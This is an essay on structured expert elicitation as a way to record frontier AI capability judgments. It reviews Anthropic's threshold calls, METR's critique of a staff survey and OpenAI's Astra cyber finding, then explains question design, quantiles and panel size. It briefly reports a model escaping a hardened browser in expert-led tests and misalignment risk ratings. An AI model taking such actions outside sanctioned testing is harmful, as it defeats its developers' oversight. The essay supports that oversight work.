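# Structured expert elicitation as an auditable record of AI risk judgments

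## Capability judgments by AI developers and the case for recording them

Structured expert elicitation is a fixed, documented procedure for obtaining numerical judgments from experts and combining them into one answer. Nuclear engineers, volcanologists and conservation biologists have used it for decades, mostly for events too rare or too dangerous to observe on purpose. Developers of the most advanced AI models now face a similar problem. Whenever they finish a new model, they must judge whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, break into well-defended computers, or take over the work of AI research. They rely partly on tests and partly on the opinions of people who have used the model, and they usually publish those opinions only in outline.

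### Thresholds and calls

Most large developers have a written safety framework that names capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which the company says stronger safeguards become necessary. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of company frameworks, reports that most developers check whether a model has reached a threshold by using model evaluations, which are organised tests of what a model can do. A capability call is the judgment that a particular model has or has not reached a threshold.

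The thresholds are written in ordinary language. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can stand in for the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. Both concern uplift, which is how much access to a model raises a person's or group's ability to do something. Anthropic adds in footnotes that "well-resourced" might mean having millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and that the scarce experts might number in the hundreds. Someone still has to decide what counts as standing in for an expert.

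Anthropic will treat a further threshold, for AI research, as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress runs at double its earlier rate and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. The second condition includes a number, but Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity is different from doubling the rate of progress, so two people could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the threshold has been met. The company acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has passed a threshold.

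### When models pass the tests

A model that fails basic questions about viruses is not going to replace a virologist, so a low test score more or less settles the capability judgment. A high score is much weaker evidence, because answering questions is a small part of making a weapon. Tests therefore help most while models are still failing them. A test is saturated once models score so high that it no longer distinguishes them from one another or from the level of capability that matters.

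When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February, it reported that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low (Anthropic, 2026). Passing those tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity" and said its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it had expected. A large laboratory trial that the company supported had not resolved the matter, because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

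Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety report released with the model in September, illustrates the problem. On a set of virology questions with images, expert humans averaged 0.221, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, and the two earlier models in the comparison scored 0.55 and 0.59. Mythos 5.1 also scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two longer virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic had set as the mark of notable ability. Anthropic concluded from these results only that the model "may" cross CB-1, and it applied the safeguards as a precaution.

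Anthropic did not run its automated AI research tasks on Mythos 5.1, because recent models had already beaten the highest human scores on many of them. The most significant factor in its judgment was that its own staff had used the model in their daily work and it did not seem close to replacing them. For an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, the company had surveyed some of its staff on this question, and outsiders later reviewed the survey. Anthropic also relied on internal measures of how fast its research was moving, but it has withheld many of them from the public as sensitive. It still judged the risk low, but with less confidence than before, citing the saturation of its most concrete tests and early signs of possible acceleration.

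Expert judgment can also support a finding that a model has reached a capability threshold. In August 2026 OpenAI was testing Astra, then unreleased, against the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its own framework. One of the two ways a model can reach that threshold is to find and exploit unknown security flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, said that test results "in addition to expert assessments" meant the company could not rule out Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that by 1 September the company had concluded that the model met the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built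 a new version of the test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, a JavaScript engine. In expert-led assessments, Astra then broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

Cybersecurity capabilities are easier to judge than biological ones because anyone with the right access can rerun a working attack. No developer is going to demonstrate a novel pathogen, so experts in biology must judge how far a written plan would get in a laboratory. But even the cybersecurity judgment about Astra required someone to generalize from one browser and one operating system to "many" critical systems. OpenAI did not state in either announcement how many experts it had consulted, what it had asked them, or whether they agreed.

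### What an outsider can and cannot check

Anthropic published more about its experts. Specialists worked with Mythos 5.1 on catastrophic scenarios and rated its uplift on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights on a par with a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. If Anthropic had recruited only the third chemist, or only the other two, its chemistry evidence would have looked quite different.

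Other evidence suggested that the model might have crossed CB-2. In a planning exercise on a hypothetical engineered crop disease, biologists worked alongside people skilled in using language models. Graders could not reliably tell the teams with specialists in plant disease from those with general microbiologists, and the best generalist team beat a specialist team on every measure. The model seems to have made up for missing expertise, which is roughly what CB-2 is about, though the specialists were not world-leading and the task was defensive. Anthropic nevertheless judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment, and errors that only an expert would catch. These reasons are sensible and the judgment may well be right, but readers cannot work out how much each piece of evidence counted or what result would have changed the judgment.

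Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, made the complaint more bluntly about the next model in the series, calling the assessments "a function of vibes". Mowshowitz, a writer who regularly reviews these documents, thinks the method usually leads to good decisions, and he agreed that the newer model falls short of CB-2. But he wanted to know what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold. He rejected the judgment that the model had not crossed the AI research threshold, citing an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9 and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic's threshold is a factor of 2. Because the estimate's range includes 2, the judgment depends on how likely one thinks the upper part of the range is and on whether METR's factor measures the same thing as the one in the policy,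 and recording only "not crossed" leaves out both considerations.

Support for outside checks extends beyond critics. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts from government, business, universities and civil society about 98 statements in the autumn of 2024. Participants generally agreed that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds. They were particularly concerned about conflicts of interest, since a company can stay below its own threshold by underestimating a risk, deliberately or not. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomed these as a gain in transparency but observed that they "still largely rely on self-reporting".

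Recording capability judgments matters even when developers err on the side of caution, as Anthropic did at CB-1 and again when it widened its biology safeguards for Mythos 5.1 without conceding that the model had reached CB-2. Precaution becomes more burdensome at higher thresholds, and Anthropic admits that its internal uncertainty makes a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. The judgments are also getting harder. In June 2026 Anthropic described its CB-2 decision on Mythos 5, the predecessor of Mythos 5.1, as "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". When tests no longer settle whether a model has reached a threshold, these judgments are the main evidence, and developers should record them at least as carefully as they already record test scores.

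### Asking experts in a structured way

Treating expert opinion as data goes back to the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked for the US Air Force. In the early 1950s Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven specialists there how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. They used repeated questionnaires instead of a meeting, and called the approach Delphi. The next big step was WASH-1400, a 1975 US government study of reactor accidents. Norman Rasmussen, who led it, documented every step of the expert assessments so that other scientists could review them. Readers could then see how widely the experts differed, which raised the questions of whom to believe and how to combine their answers. In the 1980s Roger Cooke, a mathematician in Delft, proposed testing experts on questions from their own field with known answers and giving more weight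 to those who do well. He set out the method in a 1991 book.

Four procedures recur in the later literature. In the Delphi method, experts give anonymous estimates over several rounds. Between rounds, a facilitator, who runs the exercise and gives no estimates, shows the group its answers and reasons. Under the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), experts estimate privately, discuss their differences, and estimate privately again before the facilitator averages the second set. Cooke's Classical Model adds calibration questions, whose true answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. The analyst uses each expert's scores on these to weight their answers to the target questions, which are the ones the decision depends on. In the SSHAC process for assessing earthquake hazard, named after the US Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, experts document their evaluation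 of the evidence and peer reviewers examine it.

All four need experts to express uncertainty in numbers. One way to do this is to give quantiles. A quantile is a value that an uncertain quantity has a stated chance of falling below. Suppose a woman drives to the same airport every week and predicts how long each trip will take. A single estimate of 50 minutes wouldn't show how sure she is, so she gives a 5% quantile of 40 minutes, a 50% quantile of 50 and a 95% quantile of 75. This means she expects one trip in twenty to take less than 40 minutes, half to take less than 50, and one in twenty to take more than 75.

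Calibration is the match between such statements and what happens. Over a hundred trips, about five should take less time than her low figure and about five more than her high one. If thirty run over, she is badly calibrated, however reasonable each estimate sounded. Informativeness is how narrow the ranges are. Her neighbour, who makes the same drive, always says 35 to 100 minutes, and nine trips in ten fall in that range. He is well calibrated, but his estimate is not much help on a particular morning. If she checks the traffic first and gives a narrower range that still contains the actual time nine times in ten, she is just as well calibrated and more informative.

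An expert's calibration can only be measured over many answers, and a capability judgment is a single answer. That is why Cooke needed extra questions with known answers. Anthropic's uplift ratings have a more basic problem. A score of 2 out of 4 is neither a probability nor a prediction of an event, so no later outcome could show whether the expert was well calibrated.

### What makes a record auditable

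A record of a capability judgment is auditable if an outsider can use it to reconstruct whom the developer asked, what it asked them, what evidence they used, what each person said before and after any discussion, how the developer combined the answers, and what decision followed. The outsider can be a reviewer with full access rather than a member of the public, since details of weapons scenarios should stay confidential.

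The public account of Mythos 5.1 is a partial record of the judgments behind it. Anthropic describes its expert panel by field, prints the rating scale, and explains that participants generally used an earlier version of the model with most of its safeguards removed. It plots each expert's rating separately, which is more than most developers offer. It does not report whether the experts discussed or changed their ratings, and it gives no rule for converting those ratings into the conclusion "not crossed". The account includes no individual estimates for the decision about AI research, where staff judgment carried the most weight.

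Keeping such records is not unusual, since general risk-management standards already include recording and reporting as a routine activity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points this out but leaves recording and reporting out of its review to keep the scope manageable.

People tend to confuse whether a judgment is documented, whether it is reproducible and whether it is accurate, which makes it easy to overstate the value of a good record. A veteran engineer may correctly judge that a model has not yet reached a capability without writing anything down. A company may file every questionnaire and vote and still be wrong, and a second panel might have voted the other way.

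Reproducibility also has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, an auditor applies the stated rule to the recorded estimates and gets the same total, which checks the arithmetic. In the strong form, a different panel with the same evidence comes to about the same answer. The three chemists suggest that this is far from guaranteed with small panels. Panels that agree could also both be wrong, since experts who trained in the same places and read the same papers can all make the same mistake.

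Documentation is the only property that a developer can secure just by deciding to. Reproducibility requires a second panel, or at least a large enough first one, and accuracy requires a true answer to compare with, which for many capability judgments never becomes available. If a developer judges a model to be below CB-2 and nobody builds a new weapon with it, the judgment may have been correct, but the safeguards may have held or nobody may have tried.

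## What an outside review found in one developer's staff survey

In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research, relying mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. METR reviewed that judgment in the spring, with access to the survey questions and summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the survey provided little support for it.

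### How eleven to five became unanimous

The threshold at the time was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic had built automated tests to rule out that ability, but Opus 4.6 passed most of them. On one set of small research tasks, it scored 0.612 against a cutoff of 0.6, which the designer of the tests had set by judgment, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026).

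The company asked its staff whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software that keeps a model working through a long task). Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible.

Several of those last five had contradicted themselves elsewhere in the survey. Some, for instance, doubted that the model could manage a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It then gave the result as 0 out of 16. Anthropic also included the first answers in the system card, but in the Risk Report's summary of the survey it wrote only that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

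### Faults that a protocol addresses

The reported unanimous result was wrong because one of the five never gave a direct answer to the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", which may be true, but a missing answer should not be counted as a no. METR (2026) called this a significant issue in the summary of its original review. It dropped the point from the updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), because it expected Anthropic to correct the text. In Delphi or IDEA, experts enter their own final answers, and the facilitator records a missing answer as blank.

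A more serious problem was the answer scale. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had privately put the chance at 45%, they would all have ticked "unlikely", and Anthropic could have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold, even though its staff thought the odds were nearly even. The result would have looked the same if they had all put the chance at 1%. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people write in any percentage. In structured protocols, experts give a number directly. Changing the scale is probably the easiest fix on the list, and without it the survey cannot support a rating of "very low", however many people take part.

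The wording also favoured one answer. Anthropic titled the survey "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" (ASL-4 is the company's name for the next level of safeguards) and opened it by saying that the answers were a main input on "ruling out or in" that level. The crucial question was in a table whose heading described capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR didn't object to telling people what a survey is for, but it thought the title and opening might nudge respondents towards ruling ASL-4 out, and that the table's heading might lead them to understate what the model could do. Someone with no stake in the answer should draft the questions and test them on a few people first.

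METR rated the follow-up a minor issue. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five respondents hard, though it had seen only summaries of the conversations. That rating seems generous. By Anthropic's own account, almost a third of its panel had either misread the question or not thought it through, and Anthropic had no reason to assume that the confusion was limited to those five. Nobody asked the other eleven whether they had imagined a harder threshold. Estimates of how much the model raised people's productivity ran from 30% to 700%. If whoever reported 700% also answered "unlikely", that pair of answers was at least as odd as the ones Anthropic queried. Delphi and IDEA give everyone a second round, in which the five might still have lowered their answers but some of the eleven might have raised theirs.

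The follow-up may not have been necessary. Anthropic had set no rule in advance for interpreting the answers, but it said it would expect a model over the threshold to draw many positive responses, from most or all parts of the company. Five out of sixteen falls short of that, so Anthropic could have published the original split and defended the same conclusion. If it had written down its rule before opening the survey, it would have had much less reason to tidy up the answers afterwards.

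METR also wanted a panel larger than sixteen people, and a description of what access each participant had to the model and for how long. Some of the use participants described was of earlier versions. An elicitation protocol would have the facilitator give everyone the same evidence and note what each person had used. Its last complaint was that Anthropic had asked about "modest" improvements to scaffolding but left out "modest" when it reported the result. This made the finding sound slightly stronger, which Anthropic could have prevented by printing the question word for word.

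### Faults that no protocol would cure

The participants may not have known the answer. METR was sceptical that people can judge how AI affects their work, because of its trial of AI and developer productivity. It was even more doubtful that people who had spent little time with a model could estimate the most it might do with better tools. Calibration questions can reveal this weakness, and performance weighting can reduce the influence of the weakest judges, but neither gives participants the knowledge they lack.

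Choosing different participants helps only up to a point. Anthropic's earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users of its models, but this time it deliberately included people in infrastructure and maintenance. It explained in a footnote that heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, while people who rarely use a model can't say much about what it can do. Choosing between staff and outsiders involves a similar trade-off. All 16 participants worked for the company whose obligations depended on the answer, but an outside panel would know much less about what an entry-level researcher there does.

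Another problem was that Anthropic asked about replacing a junior researcher completely. METR pointed out that AI could do all the engineering, run every experiment and analyse the results while humans only chose the direction of research, and that this could still speed up AI progress enormously. All 16 people could then correctly answer "no" despite the danger. A good facilitator invites experts to object to a question before they answer it, but the developer writes the threshold, and if it describes the wrong quantity, even a precise estimate is of limited use.

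Anthropic's argument also included a step that the survey did not address. The Risk Report covered automated research in any field that could upset the balance of power, including energy and weapons, and Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy for the rest. METR thought the proxy was probably sound but wanted an explicit argument for it, ideally with evidence comparing fields. METR said it was uncertain whether the lack of full automation was enough to call the risk low.

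Yet METR agreed that the overall risk was very low. Anthropic had privately shared other evidence, such as examples of the model's mistakes, which METR found useful but insufficient. METR was persuaded by its own tests of the model and by the fact that people had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. It wrote that it would likely have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the Risk Report.

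The months of public use are good evidence that Opus 4.6 could not automate research, but Anthropic could not have had that evidence when it decided to release the model. If the model had been able to automate research, public use would have revealed it only after release. So the February judgment was very likely correct, but a reviewer who had seen only Anthropic's case for it at the time should not have been convinced.

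### The surveys after Opus 4.6

In April, Anthropic surveyed its staff again for its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, and 18 people took part. One thought the company already had a replacement for an entry-level researcher, and four put the chance of having one at 50% if it spent three months improving the scaffolding. Anthropic did not hold a "clarifying dialogue" this time and published the answers as people had given them. That is better practice, although it also told readers it suspected such a dialogue would lower the numbers, as it had in February.

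The survey gave similar results in February, when 5 of 16 people initially answered positively, and in April, when 5 of 18 did. Yet Anthropic considered Mythos Preview a bigger advance than it would have expected from its earlier models, and staff reported being about four times as productive with it as without AI, compared with a median of twice as productive for Opus 4.6. That comparison is rough because the surveys used different averages and answer options, but a survey whose results barely change after an advance of that size is not much use for detecting when a model crosses a threshold.

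The survey also addressed an outdated threshold. By April, Anthropic's policy had adopted its present two conditions, replacing all of its researchers or doubling the pace of progress, but the survey still asked about one entry-level job. A "no" to that question is decent evidence against the first condition but very little evidence about the second.

Anthropic had other evidence on the second condition, some of it uncomfortable. An index that combines many benchmark scores indicated that its models had been improving between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where one splits the trend. The company attributed this to advances by human researchers, which it had confirmed by interviewing the people involved, but conceded that this was the evidence it could least substantiate in public. It also estimated that a fourfold gain in productivity would less than double the pace of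 progress, and that doubling it would take a gain roughly ten times larger. That estimate depends on how strongly progress responds to researchers' output, which is uncertain and which a panel could have estimated in quantiles.

When Anthropic looked into early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions, the contributions turned out to be smaller than claimed. Anthropic acknowledged that checking only the positive claims introduces some selection bias. This is the same asymmetry as in February, but this time the company pointed it out itself.

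The survey had little effect on Anthropic's conclusion. Anthropic relied mainly, as it later did for Mythos 5.1, on its impression from daily use that the model was not close to replacing its staff. It described this as a qualitative judgment by its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of applying the policy, who had talked to employees and watched how research was going. Anthropic said the judgment was informed but that it was "inherently difficult to make its basis legible". It was also less confident in this judgment than in the one it made for any earlier model. Sixteen tick-box answers are a poor record, but they are more useful to an auditor than one person's impression of many conversations, which leaves almost nothing to check even if that person is right.

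Anthropic relied on comparison for several later models. It concluded in May that Opus 4.8 did not go beyond its most capable model, and made similar comparisons for Sonnet 5 in June and Opus 5 in July. This is a reasonable shortcut, since a weaker model should not cross a threshold that a stronger one has not reached. But any mistake in the original judgment carries over, so an auditor checking the Opus 4.8 conclusion would have to trace it back to the Responsible Scaling Officer's impressions of Mythos Preview.

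### What "low" meant in August

Anthropic published its second Risk Report in August. It again judged that its models had not doubled the pace of AI progress, but said it was "less confident in this assessment", SiliconANGLE reported. It rated the risk from automated research "low".

It is hard to tell whether that was an increase. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the document for people in cybersecurity, says the rating stayed at "low". But Anthropic had rated the same risk "very low" in the summary table of its February report. Elsewhere in that report, it argued that the model's limits were enough to consider the risk "low for the time being", and described all four of its main risks as low. If Anthropic had written 1% in February and 3% in August (invented figures), the increase would be clear.

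The rating for misalignment, the risk that a model takes harmful actions its developer didn't intend, clearly rose from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the company still thought its argument supported "very low" but chose "low" because it had become less certain. Mowshowitz agreed with the choice.

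That may well be the prudent rating, but it combines the best estimate of the risk and the uncertainty around that estimate in one word. Suppose an expert's best estimate stays the same while the range around it widens. If the expert gives quantiles, the 50% figure is unchanged and the 95% figure rises, so readers can see that only the uncertainty grew. On a verbal scale, the same change might appear as a higher rating, as it did for misalignment, or as a remark about confidence beside the rating, as it did for automated research. In February, Anthropic had reported the two separately when it rated the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons as low "but with substantial uncertainty".

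The August report also included results from a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, the later Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased model the company calls Model 2 scored 62.8%. A measure like this could eventually replace part of the staff survey, but experts would still have to decide what score amounts to replacing a researcher. At this point, there was no counterpart to METR's February review. Mowshowitz noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an Anthropic oversight body that can request an outside review of the report, had not requested one.

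### How OpenAI's account compares

METR could find these faults because Anthropic had published its survey results and privately shared the questions. OpenAI's two announcements about Astra contained too little about its experts for a similar review. But OpenAI's conclusion was also easier to support, because a developer can show that a model has a capability by pointing to a demonstration, as OpenAI did with Astra's attacks. Anthropic was trying to establish that a capability was absent, which no single demonstration can do. The missing details about experts would matter much more if OpenAI announced that a model had stayed below a threshold.

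In his review *Claude Opus 4.6*, written when the model came out, Mowshowitz reacted to Anthropic's reliance on a staff survey with "Yikes" and added that every other developer's system was worse. That is one commentator's opinion, but it points to an awkward incentive to disclose less. Reviewers can draw up a list of objections like METR's when a company publishes its answer scale and first-round answers, but they have nothing specific to criticise when it reports only "expert assessments".

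## Writing the questions and choosing the panel

Many of the mistakes METR found in Anthropic's survey occurred when Anthropic wrote the questions and picked the sixteen participants. In a structured elicitation, an analyst does this work and later processes the answers.

### From a threshold to a question

Decision analysts check a question by imagining a clairvoyant, someone who knows every fact about the world, including the future, but can't read the questioner's mind. A question passes the clairvoyance test if the clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it means. "Will this model significantly help a novice make a biological weapon?" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask who counts as a novice, how much help is significant, and what the novice would use without the model.

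That question is close to the wording of Anthropic's CB-1 threshold. An analyst could fix it by asking experts to imagine 100 people with an undergraduate biology degree and no further laboratory training. Each person has six months, a fixed budget and a listed set of equipment to attempt a harmless procedure that takes similar skills. The experts would estimate how many people would succeed with a named version of the model, and how many with only textbooks and a search engine. Nobody has to run this trial. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, ask only that the questions in a structured protocol be "hypothetically verifiable".

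If the experts expect 5 people in a hundred to succeed without the model and 12 with it, someone must still decide whether the extra seven make the model's help significant. That is a decision about how much risk to accept, so the developer should make it, preferably before seeing the estimates. The harmless procedure in the new question may also be easier or harder than the real one it stands in for. An auditor should therefore compare the question with the threshold, since even a clear question may not measure what the threshold covers.

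*The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* (Knol, Slottje and colleagues, 2010) describes four kinds of unclear wording. A word can be vague, like "likely", or ambiguous, with two distinct meanings. A question can depend on a context that the experts have to guess, or leave out details that they fill in differently. Even slight rephrasing has changed numerical answers by 4 to 15%, which could be enough to raise a pooled estimate of 19% above a 20% threshold. AI questions are also prone to unclear wording. Baret, Révai and colleagues report that when the OECD asked computer scientists whether AI could pass a test written for adults, some judged whether it could answer those particular questions, while others judged whether it had a much broader skill.

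Such misreadings are easiest to spot in the experts' written reasons. If one expert's reasons concern planning and another's concern laboratory work, they have answered different questions, and the average of their numbers means little. Bojke, Soares and colleagues (2021), in *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making*, compared 16 published guidelines and found that they all agreed on only a few points, including collecting reasons and piloting the questions. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, suggest piloting by asking one or two specialists to comment on every question and document. If a record contains no drafts and no pilot comments, the panel was probably the first to test the wording. Untested questions may be misunderstood, and the experts in *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human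 Health Risks*, a study of two flame retardants, warned afterwards that such misunderstandings might have influenced the results.

### A question for three experts

In an invented example, a developer has promised stronger safeguards once AI has at least doubled the speed of the developer's research. It has said in advance that it will act if the pooled chance that this has happened reaches 20%. The pooled chance is a weighted average of the experts' individual estimates.

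"The speed of its research" would not get past the clairvoyant, so the analyst has to make some choices. The unit is working hours of research staff, which leaves out time spent waiting for computers. The tasks are the 200 on the research plan for July to September, as it stood on 1 July, because people with AI take on jobs they would otherwise have skipped, and counting those could inflate the factor. The comparison is with no AI models at all, rather than with last year's, and the results must pass the same internal review. The question becomes:

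> For every 100 working hours that staff spent on these 200 tasks with AI, how many would they have needed without any AI model?

An answer of 200 hours corresponds to a factor of two. The analyst asks for hours because Bojke and colleagues advise against asking for ratios directly, and because experts find it harder to think in unfamiliar terms. Knol and colleagues describe a more extreme case, a Dutch study of bacteria on chicken meat. The experts could not put numbers on the risk model's parameters, so the organisers asked about quantities the experts knew and derived the parameters from the answers.

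Expert A is a research engineer at the developer who uses its models all day and owns shares in the company. Expert B is a university economist who has run trials of how software affects people's work. Expert C tests AI models at a nonprofit and has used this one for a month. Each gives a 5%, a 50% and a 95% quantile in hours and, as a check, separately gives the chance that the true figure is 200 or more. An expert whose 95% quantile is 180 hours has put only a 5% chance on anything above 180, so they cannot also put a 20% chance on 200 or more. If the record contains both answers, the expert misunderstood something and the facilitator didn't notice.

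Because the factor measures hours saved, a developer whose threshold concerns the pace of AI progress, as Anthropic's does, would need another question.

### Splitting and conditions

Some risks are too big to estimate in one go. All 16 guidelines in the comparison by Bojke and colleagues recommend breaking a quantity into smaller, more observable ones, though the authors found little experimental evidence for most choices in elicitation. For a weapon, the analyst might ask for the chance that a group makes a workable plan, the chance that it then succeeds in the laboratory, and the chance that it then manages to use the result. The chance of all three is the product:

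P(plan, lab and use) = P(plan) × P(lab, given plan) × P(use, given plan and lab)

The words "given plan" matter because the groups that can make the plan are probably more skilled, and so more likely to be able to do the laboratory work. Suppose one group in ten can make the plan and one in ten can do the laboratory work. Multiplying these rates gives 1%, but if half the groups that can plan can also do the laboratory work, 5% can do both. An auditor can look for this mistake by checking whether each question after the first states what the expert should assume.

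Splitting a question into factors can also multiply errors. If an expert overstates each of five factors by half, the product is about 7.6 times too high. It helps to ask the expert for the overall chance as well, and for an explanation of any large gap between that estimate and the product. A chain of factors covers only one route to the harm, so the record should list the routes the analyst left out.

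Conditional questions can also record how an expert would interpret a test result before anyone sees it. Suppose the developer in the example is about to test whether its model can reproduce ten of its recent research papers. An expert puts the chance of a pass at 30%, and the chance of a factor of two or more at 40% if the model passes and 5% if it fails. The overall chance of a factor of two or more must then be 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 5%, or 15.5%, so the expert's answers are inconsistent if they also gave an overall chance of 30%.

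If everyone on the panel gave those answers, a pass would take the pooled chance over the 20% line and a failure would leave it well below. The answers would then show which result would change the decision, which Mowshowitz found missing from Anthropic's CB-2 judgment. If the two conditional answers were 17% and 14%, neither result would change the decision, and the developer might skip the test. Experts can still change their minds afterwards, but a reader will see that they did and can ask why.

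Sometimes the condition is simply an assumption that keeps the experts answering the same question. In a European study of very fine air pollution, also described by Knol and colleagues, the organisers told experts to assume that the particles caused heart problems, then asked how likely each proposed mechanism was. Without that instruction, an expert who doubted the link would have given every mechanism a low figure, and nobody could have distinguished that doubt from doubt about the mechanisms themselves.

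### Why the answers should be numbers

A precise question is of little use if experts can answer "unlikely", because readers may not interpret the word as the expert meant it. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 members of the public sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers had in mind. US intelligence agencies have an official range for each term; "likely" means 55 to 80%. The researchers measured the overlap between each reader's range and the official one as a share of everything the two ranges covered. This share averaged 32% for readers who saw only the words, 66% for those who also saw the official numbers in brackets after the word, and 39% for those given a link to a table of definitions, which fewer than half of them clicked.

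Of the four terms tested, people agreed least on the meaning of "unlikely". Their best guesses had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points, compared with 13 for "likely". This is a problem for capability judgments, because a company that believes its model is below a threshold would naturally say the model is "unlikely" to have reached it.

These were lay readers, but professionals can differ just as much. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* (2025), 10 of 19 avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean a chance of 50% or less, and one took it to mean that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. Some of them may regard even a 10% chance of an avalanche as high, and people who think about AI catastrophes could easily do the same.

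Official definitions don't fully solve the problem, because organisations define the words differently. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists "likely" as 66 to 90% for the European Food Safety Authority, 66 to 100% for the UN's climate panel and 60 to 90% for NATO. The food safety authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes experiments in which people took "unlikely" to describe things that never happen. They did this even when a number followed the word, but not when the number came first, as in "20% chance (unlikely)".

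A numerical range shows an expert's uncertainty more directly than a vague word does. An expert who has little idea of the answer can give quantiles of 105 and 400 hours, and everyone can see how uncertain the expert is. This addresses the usual objection to numbers, which is that they suggest a precision nobody has. Wintle and colleagues recount that analysts in a Canadian intelligence unit resisted numbers for this reason, but got used to them over an eight-year trial and became more open about their uncertainty.

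A developer that insists on verbal answers should at least print the numbers beside each option and keep the ranges narrow. In the Opus 4.6 survey, "unlikely" covered everything below 50%. Numeric answers can also be flawed. Hanea and Nane warn that experts new to quantiles sometimes give the same value for two of them, or put the 5% quantile of a percentage at zero, which leaves no room below it. An auditor who finds several such answers should suspect that the training was too short.

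### How many experts, and which ones

Published advice on panel size is fairly consistent. The guidelines that Bojke and colleagues compared agree on 5 to 10 experts. Hanea and colleagues cite simulations and experiments that support using 5 to 12, and a group of practitioners quoted by Knol and colleagues wanted at least six and saw less benefit beyond 12. The invented example uses three experts to keep the arithmetic short, but a real decision would need more.

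In a small panel, one expert can change the result substantially. If one expert moves from 5% to 65%, the equally weighted average moves by 20 percentage points in a panel of three and by 6 in a panel of ten. An auditor can test for this by recalculating the pooled chance without each expert in turn. If leaving out one expert moves it across the 20% line, the decision depends on that expert, and the developer should have said so. Recruiting a few spare experts is also sensible, since some will drop out.

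Large panels help less than one might expect, because experts tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that each expert's error has a standard deviation of σ and that any two experts' errors have a correlation of ρ. The error of the average of n experts then has a standard deviation of

σ × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n) × ρ)

If the correlation ρ between experts' errors is 0.5, a panel of five reduces the error to 0.77σ and a panel of twelve to 0.74σ, but no panel, however large, could reduce it below 0.71σ. If the errors were independent, twelve experts would reduce it to 0.29σ. So once a panel has five or six members, adding someone who thinks differently helps more than adding another person from the same laboratory.

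The factors from the splitting stage show which disciplines the panel needs. A virologist can judge the laboratory step but may know nothing about how armed groups recruit or plan. Experts should be able to decline a question. Those on the flame-retardant panel complained that they had no box for "out of my expertise" and could only report very low confidence. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (2023), the more accurate participants were also more likely to remark that a research claim was outside their field. If every expert on a panel spanning three disciplines has answered every question, some of the answers are probably guesses.

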